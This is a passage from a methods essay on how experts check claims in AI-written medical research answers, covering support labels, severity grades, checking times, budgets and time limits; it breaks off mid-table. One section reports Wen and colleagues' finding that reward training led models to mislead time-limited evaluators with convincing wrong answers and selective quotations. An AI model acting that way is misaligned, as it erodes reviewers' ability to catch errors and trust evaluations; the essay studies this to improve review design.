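In one partially supported claim, Claude advised low-dose aspirin in pregnancy from week 12. The quote supported the drug, dose and purpose but did not mention the starting week. Readers can't tell from a "partially supported" label whether the unsupported part is a trivial detail or the one that matters most.

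The researchers also recorded why support fell short. For Claude Opus 5, 347 of 401 shortfalls were extra details that the quote did not cover. In 40, the model made a recommendation sound stronger than the source did. In nine, it widened the group of patients, and in five it turned an association into a cause. The last three errors were less common but deserve particular attention because they can change a research answer's conclusion. The colchicine recommendation for "all patients" is an example of widening the group.

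Truth can also be graded. In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, researchers gave a language model the options false, mostly false, half true, true and uncertain. If a human reviewer rates a single claim half true, it probably needs to be split into smaller claims.

An "uncertain" or "cannot judge" label is useful because it spares reviewers from guessing. But reviewers may choose it for different reasons. If the claim is outside their specialty, another reviewer is needed. If they can't open the paper, they need library access. If good studies disagree, that is a finding about the evidence, and the review should report it. A short list of reasons beside the label would let reviewers show which one applies.

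### How serious an error is

Severity grades distinguish a wrong dose from a wrong enrolment figure, which support labels treat as equal. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) applied such grades to clinical notes that GPT-4 had written from transcripts of mostly mock consultations. They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, mainly to compare prompts and ways of producing the notes.

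Two doctors from a pool of 50 checked each note against its transcript. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if it had no basis in the transcript, and marked an omission if the note left out a clinically relevant sentence from the transcript. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

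| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in notes | 49,590 in transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues stress that a given hallucination was more likely than a given omission to be major, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. The counts per note in the last row of the table are easier to compare than the two overall error rates, because one rate is a share of note sentences and the other a share of transcript sentences.

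The rates are averages over prompts that the team was deliberately changing, so they are a better measure of these experiments than of GPT-4. One series of changes cut major omissions from 61 to zero in 25 notes. In another experiment, the model listed the facts before writing the note and produced 25 major hallucinations, compared with four under an earlier prompt. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and their starting prompts came from the company's product.

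For major errors, the team combined two further grades, one for the possible consequence and one for how often such errors occurred. A single death counts as a "major" consequence and several deaths as "catastrophic". Considering the number of patients harmed also makes sense for research answers, because a wrong conclusion can affect the treatment of many people. The frequency grade needs more care because it measures how often the model makes an error, not how likely an error is to hurt someone once it reaches a reader.

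A simpler option is to ask about harm alone. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians rated the harm of wrong next steps in patient care using five classes from the World Health Organization: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. They gave a short written reason for each rating, and rated 13 of the 259 wrong steps as causing no harm.

These scales suit advice about patients. A researcher who reads a summary of trials may not treat anyone, so the harm from an error is less direct. For research answers, a major error could be defined as one that would change the answer's conclusion. Leaving out CLEAR SYNERGY would be a major error, while getting COLCOT's enrolment wrong by ten patients would be a minor one.

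### Grading what is missing

The doctors in Asgari's study could find omissions because they had the full transcript. A research question comes with no such record, so someone must decide what a good answer should contain before an expert can check for omissions.

The team behind *First, do NOHARM* did this for its clinical cases before scoring any answers. Eight language models proposed 17,278 possible actions, such as tests, drugs and referrals. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 4,249. Three physicians then rated every action on a nine-point scale without seeing one another's ratings:

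| Rating | Meaning | Error | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 or 7 | The doctor should do it | Leaving it out | Severe, moderate or mild |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None | None recorded |
| 3, 2 or 1 | The doctor should not do it | Recommending it | Mild, moderate or severe |

One number records both whether an action is right and how much a mistake would matter. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe; otherwise, it dropped by one grade. This rule prevents one unusually strict rater from making an error count as severe, but some dangerous errors may count as moderate as a result. Actions in the uncertain range receive no harm grade, even if they could badly hurt a patient.

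The researchers also scored an imaginary adviser who recommended nothing. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any AI system they tested. Without this comparison, a reader might take a system's error rate as the harm it adds, even though doing nothing may cause more harm.

The researchers calculated an overall score by giving mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. They chose these weights because the ranking of the systems stayed stable when the weights changed slightly. Stability is a sensible test of a ranking, but it doesn't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad for a patient as a mild one. Counting errors separately at each severity level avoids this assumption.

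NOHARM's finding that omissions caused most of the severe errors also needs some caution. The automatic scorer often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of the question. The list of actions began with suggestions from eight language models, so it could lack an action that all of them overlooked. For research answers, the list of expected facts should come from systematic reviews and from experts who haven't yet seen the AI answer.

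Another approach is to grade omissions once for the whole answer. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions on a scale of 0 to 4. In one scenario about reducing the risks of a dangerous behaviour, GPT-5.2 scored the maximum of 4, while four of the other five models scored 1. Grading the whole answer avoids having to attach an omission to a claim that was never made, but a reader can't tell from the single score which fact is missing.

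### Exact quotes instead of whole papers

A citation usually points to an entire paper, so the reviewer has to search for the relevant passage. *Verifiable by Construction* tested a way to shorten the search. Fourteen models answered 222 questions using US guidelines on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. After each claim, the model had to copy the guideline text that supported it. Software can confirm that the copied text appears in the guideline, so the reviewer only has to compare the short claim with the short passage.

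Most models could copy accurately, but many quoted too little text. GPT-5 mini did best, with exact quotes that fully supported 78.3% of its claims. Claude Opus 5 attached exact quotes to 98.0% of its claims, but only 37.1% of its claims were fully supported by what it quoted. That share rose to 85.1% when a language model searched the guideline sections Claude had already read, which shows that Claude had often read the evidence but not quoted enough of it. Most models improved when the researchers told them to quote support for every point.

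Two of the researchers tested the language model that judged support by labelling 70 cases without seeing its verdicts. Both sets of labels closely matched the verdicts (kappa 0.86 and 0.81).

The method has promise for claim-level review, but *Verifiable by Construction* did not time any reviewers, so the time it saves is unknown. The test also favoured the models because the researchers derived each question from a guideline section, so an answer was known to exist. Answers to research questions often have to weigh trials that disagree, and no single quote can support a statement about all of them.

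A quote can also leave out a condition that appears in the next sentence of the paper. Reviewers should see the quote highlighted in its original paragraph, with a link to the full paper. This takes a little longer to read but gives them a chance to notice what the model left out.

### What to show the reviewer

Reviewers should not know which model wrote an answer, because they may favour a product they use. Feng and colleagues removed the names, showed answers in random order and gave them all the same format. Citations could still reveal which system wrote an answer, since each tends to cite different sources in its own style, so the researchers randomly assigned about two thirds of the physicians to see text alone and the rest to see text with citations. The overall results were similar in both groups. Splitting an answer into claims should make the model even harder to identify, because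 rewriting removes much of the style.

Showing citations saves time, and reviewers need to see a source to judge whether it backs a claim. But citations also steer reviewers towards the evidence that the model chose. A reviewer who received only the COLCOT report could confirm four of the six colchicine claims without learning that a larger trial had found no benefit. Citations can also reassure reviewers too much. Primary care doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* said that checking a model's references made them feel more secure.

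Withholding the sources, as in the review of an AI research system called Kosmos, avoids this narrowing, but then reviewers can't assess the citations. The most careful solution is for the reviewer to first judge whether the claim is true, using their own search, and then see the citation and judge whether it supports the claim. A quicker option is to show the model's citations from the start, together with a recent systematic review chosen independently of the model.

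Software can also point reviewers to the relevant passage. In Asgari's study, it highlighted the transcript sentences that most closely matched each part of the note. This makes a long transcript manageable, but if the software highlights the wrong sentence, a hurried doctor may mark a correct statement as a hallucination, so reviewers should also have easy access to the full text.

Reviewers could also be shown the model's reasoning, but none of these studies tested the effect of doing so. The reasoning could help them check a calculated figure, such as a difference in risk between two groups, because they could follow the steps. But it is also an argument for the model's conclusion, and a fluent argument may persuade a reviewer who would otherwise have looked further. Until someone tests this, the safer course is to show the reasoning only after the reviewer has recorded a first verdict,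 and to keep both verdicts if the reviewer changes their mind.

First-pass reviewers should not see anyone else's verdict either, including a language model's. If they do, agreement may only mean that one reviewer followed another, or that a doctor trusted the model too readily (automation bias). NOHARM followed this rule, but SourceCheckup is less clear. The majority view of three doctors matched GPT-4's verdict on 88% of 284 pairs of statements and sources, but Wu and colleagues in one place describe the doctors' task as deciding whether GPT-4's verdict was correct. If the doctors saw that verdict before giving their own, the 88% probably overstates how often they would have agreed with GPT-4 independently.

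## How long does it take to check one claim?

Average checking times in published studies range from 18 seconds to about 20 minutes per claim. The fastest reviewers judged single sentences, mostly without reading the neighbouring ones. The slowest read ten trial abstracts and wrote a paragraph to justify each verdict. Anyone who uses one of these figures to plan a review needs to know what the reviewers did in that time.

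### Half a minute per sentence

In *Improving medical experts’ efficiency of misinformation detection*, Nabożny, Balcerzak and colleagues (2022) timed nine medical experts as they rated sentences from 247 online health articles. The two cardiologists, one gynaecologist, three psychiatrists and three paediatricians each judged only sentences from their own specialty. The researchers chose topics that cause arguments online, such as statins, vaccination and antibiotics for children.

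Software split the articles into just over 10,000 sentences and showed them to experts in random order with a few keywords. The experts could reveal neighbouring sentences for context and look things up in medical databases. Each expert rated about 1,000 sentences as credible, non-credible or neutral. A true sentence could count as non-credible if it might mislead. For example, statins do lower coenzyme Q10 levels, but doctors may object to mentioning only this because it could discourage patients from taking a drug they need.

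The average time per sentence ranged from 18 seconds in cardiology to 35 seconds in psychiatry. Most ratings were quick, but a few took much longer. To estimate an expert's daily output, the researchers assumed an eight-hour day with a 15-minute break every hour, which leaves six hours of work. That is enough time for 617 sentences at 35 seconds each or 1,200 at 18 seconds. At about 40 sentences per article, an expert could check 15 to 30 articles a day.

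These speeds are realistic for screening web pages but not for checking research answers, where comparing a hazard ratio with a trial report takes longer than 18 seconds. The experts did not have to find a source or give a reason, and they needed no surrounding text for 80% of the sentences.

Only about 18% of the sentences were non-credible, so the researchers also looked for a way to spend less of the experts' time on credible ones. They grouped the sentences into passages of three and trained a separate classifier for each of ten topics to recognise passages that were probably credible. Removing those passages from the queue raised the share of queued passages with at least one non-credible sentence from 28% to 54%, averaged over the topics. The share rose from 20% to 67% for antibiotics in children, but only from 38% to 49% for psychiatry.

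An expert would therefore find about twice as many bad passages in the same time, if each passage still took as long to judge. The researchers calculated this gain from sentences that experts had already rated, and no expert worked through the shortened queue. The real gain may be smaller, because 27% of non-credible sentences needed a neighbouring sentence for context, compared with 19% of credible ones. The filter also hid some errors, since 14% of the passages it removed on heart supplements contained a non-credible sentence. A team could use the same method to find errors in AI answers faster, but the error rate in the filtered queue would overstate how often the system is wrong.

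### From two minutes to twenty

Checking takes longer when reviewers have more to read. *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinical doctoral students needed around two minutes to analyse a medical question with two answers. That is close to the median of 127 seconds in Feng's study, where physicians also compared pairs of answers. In both studies, reviewers judged whole answers and did not give a separate verdict on each claim.

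In two other studies, checking a claim took about 2.4 minutes on average. For *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) asked 25 clinicians to check 13,290 statements from summaries of hospital stays against the patients' notes. Three clinicians judged each statement, giving 39,870 verdicts in 1,618 hours. In *ExpertQA*, experts spent an average of 13.83 minutes on each answer, and the average answer had 5.79 claims. That time included correcting the claims, but the experts had written the questions themselves and so already knew the subject. Each claim was a whole sentence, because checking smaller claims would have cost considerably more.

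In Jung and colleagues' test of SciConBench's scoring, doctors reported taking an average of six minutes to compare each fact with a Cochrane review. At that rate, the 248 facts in the test set would take one doctor about 25 hours. A Cochrane review may combine dozens of studies, and the doctor has to decide whether differently worded findings mean the same thing.

*Decide less, communicate more* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest time. Its five clinical experts took about 20 minutes to check each health claim from Reddit, even though software had already found ten trial abstracts for it. They rated the relevance of every abstract in four ways, marked the key passage in the relevant ones, ranked the evidence, gave a verdict and wrote an explanation. The work often produced no answer. In the final round, 20 of 25 judgements were "No Relevant Abstracts", which an expert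 can conclude only after looking at all ten.

In the earlier example, two reviewers check each of 2,000 claims, which requires 4,000 verdicts. The last column of the table shows how much the total time depends on the task.

| Study | Task | Minutes per claim | Hours for 4,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nabożny and colleagues | Rate the credibility of a sentence | 0.3 to 0.6 | 20 to 39 |
| *ExpertQA* | Judge and correct a sentence and its evidence | 2.4 | 159 |
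| Chung and colleagues | Compare a statement with a patient's notes | 2.4 | 162 |
| Jung and colleagues | Compare a fact with a Cochrane review | 6 | 400 |
| Joseph and colleagues | Assess ten abstracts and write an explanation | 20 | 1,333 |

Some papers give only the planned time. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, budgeted 15 minutes for each of two physicians to review a test case. *CoVERT* (2022) recommended that crowdworkers spend 20 minutes checking ten tweets about COVID-19. The work may have taken more or less time, so these figures are weaker evidence than a timed study.

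### Where the minutes go

Checking a claim has up to six parts, and claims from the same answer can share some of them.

| Part | Can claims from one answer share it? |
|---|---|
| Reading the question and answer | Yes |
| Understanding the claim | No |
| Finding the source | Yes, if they rest on the same source |
| Reading the source | Partly. The reviewer gets to know the study once but has to find the passage for each claim |
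| Deciding | No |
| Writing a reason | No |

Finding a source can take longer than the rest of the check. For *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (2024), annotators searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for evidence on each claim. The researchers supplied a first search query and told annotators to stop if they had found nothing after three minutes. An unsuccessful search could therefore take longer than an average verdict in Chung's study.

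Reading the evidence is also slow. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports an experiment in which people checked non-medical claims. They took 2.53 minutes per claim when they saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia and 1.01 minutes when they saw an explanation by ChatGPT instead. Much of the difference was probably reading time, which people who use the explanation save only by trusting ChatGPT's account of the evidence.

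The wording of a claim affects how quickly a reviewer can match it to its source. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) timed 31 crowdworkers as they checked whether citations supported sentences on subjects that included medical advice. Paraphrased quotes took over 40% longer to check than exact ones. When GPT-4 wrote the answer and software added citations afterwards, checking took about three times as long as with exact quotes. Those sentences also had more citations, 3.14 on average compared with 1.19, so the crowdworkers probably spent part of the extra time reading more sources.

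The time for a whole answer is therefore:

minutes per answer = reading the answer + getting to know each source + separate work on each claim

A team can save time by giving all the claims from one answer to the same reviewer, who then opens each source only once. If several AI systems have answered the same question, their claims probably rest on many of the same trials, so one reviewer could check them all. But a reviewer who has just found a bad error may judge the next claim more harshly. Showing claims in random order, as Nabożny's team did, reduces this risk but loses most of the time saved.

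### The cost of the colchicine answer

The minutes in this table are invented to show how the calculation works. Getting to know the COLCOT report takes three minutes, the Cochrane review five and the CLEAR SYNERGY report four. "Separate work" covers understanding the claim, finding the passage, deciding and writing a short reason.

| Claim | Type | Sources | Source time | Separate work | Total if checked alone |
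|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Enrolment | Trial detail | COLCOT | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2. Treatment and dose | Trial detail | COLCOT | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 3. Main result | Trial result | COLCOT | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4. Diarrhoea | Trial result | COLCOT | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 5. Cardiovascular deaths | General effect | COLCOT, Cochrane | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 6. "All patients should take it" | Recommendation | All three | 12 | 8 | 20 |
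| **Total** | | | **32** | **19** | **51** |

Six reviewers who check one claim each need 51 minutes in total. A single reviewer who checks all six needs 32 minutes, or 5.3 per claim, which is more than a third less time. The 32 minutes consist of one minute to read the answer, 12 to get to know the three sources and 19 for the work specific to individual claims.

The recommendation is one of the six claims, but checking it takes 20 of the 51 minutes when reviewers work separately. An answer with several recommendations would take much longer to check than one that mostly lists trial details, even if both had the same number of claims.

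### Setting a time budget from a pilot

Times depend heavily on the task, so a team should measure its own before setting a time budget. A pilot of 30 to 50 claims, spread over the main types, is usually enough for a first estimate. The pilot should use the same reviewers, form and access to papers as the real work. Reviewers should practise on a few claims first, so that learning the form doesn't inflate the times. Software should record when the reviewer opens each claim and submits a verdict, with a pause button for interruptions. Recording when the reviewer opens a source also helps show whether searching or judging takes most of the time.

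The time budget should use the mean, because the mean multiplied by the number of claims gives the total time. The median, or middle value, does not reflect how long the slowest claims take. When checked alone, the six colchicine claims take a median of 5.5 minutes and a mean of 8.5, so a budget based on the median would allow 33 minutes for work that takes 51.

The team should calculate the mean checking time for each type of claim and weight it by that type's share of the full set. Suppose a set of 2,000 claims has 1,400 trial findings that take three minutes each, 400 general effects that take eight minutes and 200 recommendations that take 15 minutes. One reviewer would need about 173 hours to check them all. If the pilot had equal numbers of each type and the team used the unweighted average of 8.7 minutes, it would budget about 289 hours.

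A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of the mean time per claim. When a few claims take much longer than the rest, the standard deviation of the checking times can be as large as the mean. With a pilot of 40 claims, the 95% confidence interval would then extend about 30% either side of the estimate. The team should therefore keep some hours in reserve and update the budget after the first few hundred claims.

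Meetings and resolving disputes also take time. Joseph and colleagues held four hours of meetings with their experts. If all five attended, that added 20 expert hours to about 33 hours of checking. Chung and colleagues had to send 478 disputed statements to two more physicians.

Two reviewers checking 100 answers like the colchicine one would need 107 hours in total. *When Reviews Disagree* (2026), a study of contradictions between peer reviews of scientific papers, limited annotation to six hours a day to reduce fatigue. With that limit, 107 hours is about 18 days of work.

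Pay for those hours varies even more than checking times for similar tasks. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) paid physicians $200 an hour in the US and $125 elsewhere, so 107 hours would cost about $21,000 or $13,000. *ProMedical* (2026) paid licensed physicians $4 for a task that took about half an hour, so 107 hours would cost less than $900 at that rate. Paying per item also rewards haste, since physicians who work twice as fast earn twice as much per hour. *When Reviews Disagree* paid by the hour because its items varied so much in length and difficulty, as claims in medical answers also do.

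The team can also use the pilot's slowest claims to decide whether to set a time limit and how long it should be. The 90th percentile is the time within which reviewers finish 90% of the claims, so a limit at that point would interrupt one claim in ten. With 40 claims, only four lie above it, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the team can look at which claims they are. In the colchicine example, a ten-minute limit on claims checked alone would not affect four of the six claims, but it would cut off the checks of the two wrong ones, the claim about cardiovascular deaths and the recommendation.

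## What does a time limit do to expert verdicts?

A time limit keeps a review within its budget by cutting the slowest checks short. In the colchicine example, a ten-minute limit would interrupt only two of the six checks, but those two were checking the only incorrect claims. How much a limit distorts a review depends on how long errors take to find and on what reviewers record when time runs out.

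### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known case of hurried expert review involved exam questions rather than AI answers. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions for testing AI models. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI organised it and collected questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. Each question came with a short answer and a rationale for it. Biology and medicine make up 11% of the set and chemistry 7%, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*.

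For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reviewers with graduate degrees graded the questions before the organisers accepted them. Reviewers did not have to verify the full accuracy of a rationale if this would take more than five minutes. The instructions suggested spending three to five minutes on each question, though reviewers could spend longer, and included a score of −1 for "Unsure".

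FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, later examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions using human review and AI-backed analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse concluded that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29% of the questions (± 3.7 percentage points).

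One example shows why five minutes may not be enough to check an answer. The question was how soon staff must use a drug from a single-dose ampoule after opening it in sterile conditions. The official answer was one hour, based on a United States Pharmacopeia standard. FutureHouse read the standard as applying the one-hour limit to single-dose vials and requiring staff to use ampoules immediately, and an independent expert agreed. An online slide presentation could easily lead readers to think one hour was correct, and a hurried reviewer who found it would probably have approved the answer.

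The organisers found lower rates in their own checks. They asked several experts to review biology, chemistry and health questions, and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. If one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, the rate would have been 25%, much closer to FutureHouse's result. The organisers also note that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily confirm from published papers. For the whole exam, they estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% after students from leading US universities worked through a sample of 200 questions in full. An earlier audit had already led to corrections before this sample was checked.

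In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions using outside experts and AI models, with their own experts making the final decision. They kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and labelled 689 "uncertain" because they could not establish whether those questions were sound. Some revisions affected only the rationale, so the 1,832 revised or uncertain questions should not all be counted as having wrong answers.

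Among the biology and medicine questions that failed the first stage of this check, Zhai's team judged 66.4% of the rationales invalid, compared with 38.2% of the answers. This gap is consistent with reviewers often using the five-minute exemption, which applied to rationales. It does not prove that they did, because a long explanation also offers more opportunities for error than a short answer.

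The corrections raised every model's score. GPT-5.2 rose from 33.4% to 43.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 from 39.0% to 46.8%. None of the seven models in the researchers' table overtook another. Some of the rise may come from the method, because the team used AI models' attempts to help find and repair faulty questions. This could favour the answers that models tend to give.

In claim-level review, a wrong claim that the reviewer misses counts in the AI model's favour, so missed errors make the model look better than it is. Errors that reviewers miss in an answer key usually make models look worse than they are.

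### How the selection of questions added errors

The errors may have come from the way the organisers collected and screened questions, as well as from the five-minute rule. Questions reached the human reviewers only if leading AI models had answered them incorrectly, and the organisers offered $500,000 in prizes for the best questions. If a contributor's official answer was wrong, a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong, and the faulty question would pass the screening.

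This kind of filter can turn a low error rate into a high one. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and about 13,000 passed the filter, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Suppose for simplicity that every attempt was a different question, that 5% had a wrong official answer, and that all of these passed because the models didn't give that wrong answer. Then 3,500 of the 13,000 questions, or 27%, would be faulty before human review.

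The true starting rate is unknown, and many attempts were probably new versions of the same question. Still, the calculation shows that the problem could have arisen even with careful reviewers. Errors were probably far more common in the set they received than in ordinary exam questions, and brief checks missed many of them. To measure the effect of the time limit, researchers would have to give similar reviewers the same questions with different limits.

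In claim-level review, if a team sends experts only the claims on which an AI answer and its reference disagree, the experts will see unusually many faulty references. A pilot with ordinary claims would therefore underestimate the time they need per claim.

### When errors become more convincing

A fixed limit can also become less adequate as AI models change. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models that are now long out of date. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model to produce output that people approve of, although the approval usually comes from software that imitates human judgement.

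In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests on it. The researchers compared both groups' verdicts with answers and program tests that other people had prepared without a time limit.

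| Task | What the training rewarded | Time limit | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Predicted approval by evaluators of this task | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

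False approvals rose by 24.1 points in the first row and 18.3 points in the last, while the models became barely more accurate. When the researchers rewarded correct output instead, the trained models misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward caused the rise, rather than training in general.

Lack of effort does not explain the result. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the passage questions both before and after the model was trained. Those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's output, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540 before training, and wrote slightly more tests.

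Three minutes was too short to read the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Most people need about a quarter of an hour to read that much. The evaluators had to search the passage instead, and the model's argument influenced where they looked. Some arguments contained genuine but selective quotations from the passage, which made them hard to refute even for evaluators who checked. A doctor with a few minutes to compare a claim with a long trial report is in much the same position.

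Wen and colleagues show that reviewers can work just as hard under the same time limit and still catch a smaller share of errors. If a team reviews each new version of a model under the same limit, a falling error rate may mean only that the errors have become more convincing. Wen and colleagues did not test doctors or vary the time limits, so their results can't show how many more errors people would have caught with extra time.

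More recently, *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* compared people who had enough time for a task with people who had too little.

The 2026 experiment found that sufficient time generally improved people's judgements of relevance, trustworthiness and stance. Among people with sufficient time, those who could use a language model throughout scored 34.0% on trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for those without one. The researchers urge caution about this difference because the effect was modest, but it suggests that a longer limit may help less if reviewers can consult a chatbot while they work.

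*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) examined how the length of an AI answer affects people's ability to detect errors in it. Longer answers also took longer to read, so the researchers could not separate the effect of length from that of reading time. They suggest that future studies limit response times or record how long people spend reading.

### The limit that finds the most errors

To choose a limit, a team needs to know what share of errors its own reviewers find after two, five or ten minutes. A simple model shows how the answer determines the best limit. Suppose a reviewer who has not yet found the error in a wrong claim has the same chance of finding it in each further minute. The probability of finding it within t minutes is:

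P(t) = 1 − exp(−t/τ)

Here τ (tau) is the average time it would take to find an error with no limit. If τ is four minutes, reviewers find half of the errors within 2.8 minutes and 92% within ten. Each claim also takes s minutes of set-up, such as reading the claim and opening the source. If e is the share of claims that are wrong, then:

errors found per hour = 60 × e × P(t) ÷ (s + t)

A longer limit helps reviewers find more of the errors in the claims they check, but they check fewer claims. The number of errors found per hour peaks where its derivative is zero. With x standing for t/τ, this happens when:

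exp(x) = x + 1 + s/τ

The best limit does not depend on the share of wrong claims, so the team can set it without knowing that share. With two minutes of set-up and a τ of four minutes, x is about 0.86 and the best limit is about 3.4 minutes. At that limit, reviewers catch 58% of the errors.

The table shows what reviewers would achieve in 100 hours if 10% of claims were wrong. It assumes that they never reject a correct claim and that they mark a claim "right" if they run out of time without finding an error.

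| Limit in minutes | Claims checked | Errors present | Errors found | Share caught | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 200 | 44 | 22% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 1,500 | 150 | 59 | 39% | 3.9% |
| 3.4 | 1,105 | 110 | 64 | 58% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 857 | 86 | 61 | 71% | 7.1% |
| 8 | 600 | 60 | 52 | 86% | 8.6% |
| 10 | 500 | 50 | 46 | 92% | 9.2% |

Under the time limit that lets reviewers find the most errors, the measured error rate is 5.8%, although the true rate is 10%. Even with 1,105 claims, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4.4% to 7.1%, which excludes the true rate. Under the ten-minute limit, reviewers check fewer than half as many claims and the interval is wider, from 6.6% to 11.7%, but it includes the true rate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a general formula for the bias in the measured error rate, which also accounts for correct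 claims that reviewers wrongly reject. Using the formula to correct the measured rate requires an estimate of how many errors reviewers miss.

The best limit therefore depends on the purpose of the review. A developer who wants a list of errors to fix can use a short limit. Someone who wants to publish an error rate needs a longer one, about 9.2 minutes in this example to catch 90% of errors. If a review serves both purposes, a limit somewhat above the peak makes sense. Moving from 3.4 to 5 minutes raises the share of errors caught from 58% to 71% and reduces the number found by only about 4%.

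The best limit and the share of errors caught also depend on how long set-up takes and how long errors take to find. If set-up takes six minutes because reviewers must get to know a long systematic review, the best limit rises to 5.4 minutes and they catch 74% of errors. After a long set-up, they gain more by continuing to search. If set-up stays at two minutes but errors take twice as long to find, the best limit is 5.1 minutes and reviewers catch only 47%.

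A shared time limit can also make comparisons unfair. Suppose 10% of the claims from each of two AI systems are wrong, but errors take four minutes to find in one system's answers and eight in the other's. With a 3.4-minute limit, the apparent error rates would be 5.8% and 3.5%. The second system would look safer only because its errors were harder to find, a danger that Wen's experiments point to.

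### Where the model is too simple

Reviewers can move on as soon as they find an error, so wrong claims take less time to check than they do in the model. Accounting for this raises the best limit only slightly, from 3.4 to 3.6 minutes when 10% of claims are wrong.

A more serious problem is that some errors take longer to find than others. With a 3.4-minute limit, reviewers would catch 82% of errors that take an average of two minutes to find, but only 25% of those that take an average of twelve. A wrong enrolment figure might belong to the first group and an unjustified recommendation to the second. The system would then appear in the published results to make mostly small factual errors, because reviewers lacked the time to find the others. Setting separate limits for trial details, general effects and recommendations would reduce this distortion.

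The model also assumes that every reviewer would eventually find every error, but experience with Humanity's Last Exam suggests otherwise. In several cases, one reviewer knew of an essential fact, such as the existence of a decades-old paper, that was not apparent to the others. Extra time may not help a reviewer who doesn't know what to look for. If reviewers could never find a fifth of the errors, however long they had, the best limit would still be 3.4 minutes, but they would catch 46% of errors instead of 58%.

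A team can test these assumptions in its pilot by including claims with known errors and recording how long reviewers take to find each error. If reviewers find half the errors within about three minutes but hardly any more after ten, the rest probably require different expertise, and a longer limit would waste time.

### Hard limits, soft limits and escalation

Under a hard limit, the reviewer must stop and record a verdict or "undecided". Under a soft limit, the reviewer gets a reminder but may continue if the claim justifies it. With escalation, the reviewer passes an unfinished claim to someone with more time or more suitable expertise.

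The table compares reviewer time for the colchicine answer, using the invented times for claims that reviewers check separately and a ten-minute limit. Anyone who takes over a claim is assumed to start again and need the full time.

| Rule | Total minutes | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 51 | 4 right, 2 wrong |
| Hard limit | 39 | 4 right, 2 undecided |
| Soft limit, reviewer continues | 51 | 4 right, 2 wrong |
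| Escalation after ten minutes | 71 | 4 right, 2 wrong |
| Escalation after two minutes | 55 | 4 right, 2 wrong |

The hard limit saves about a quarter of the time, but experts working under it find neither error. It does let the team know the maximum review time in advance, which matters when the team has bought a fixed number of hours.

With a soft limit, reviewers find both errors if they use the extra time, but the team can't be sure they will. Reviewers who receive a fixed fee per claim lose money by continuing. Others may spend half an hour on an unimportant detail because it interests them. The team can ask reviewers for a short reason before they continue, which gives it some control over the cost and over which claims get extra time.

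Late escalation wastes most of the first reviewer's ten minutes, so reviewers should pass on a claim as soon as they see that it needs more time or another specialty. To save the next person some searching, they can include the sources and passages they have found, but not a provisional verdict.

For most reviews of research answers, it is sensible to combine a hard limit for minor details with early escalation of claims that could change the answer's conclusion. Alternatively, the limit can apply to the whole answer. One reviewer checking all six colchicine claims would need 32 minutes, so a 35-minute limit would be enough, and the reviewer could use time saved on the enrolment and dosage claims to check the recommendation.

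### Why "undecided" must be a label

Besides sparing reviewers from guessing when time runs out, an "undecided" label shows how much the missing verdicts could matter.

Suppose reviewers check 200 claims and mark 20 wrong, 150 right and 30 undecided. The error rate depends on what happens to the 30.

| Treatment of undecided claims | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
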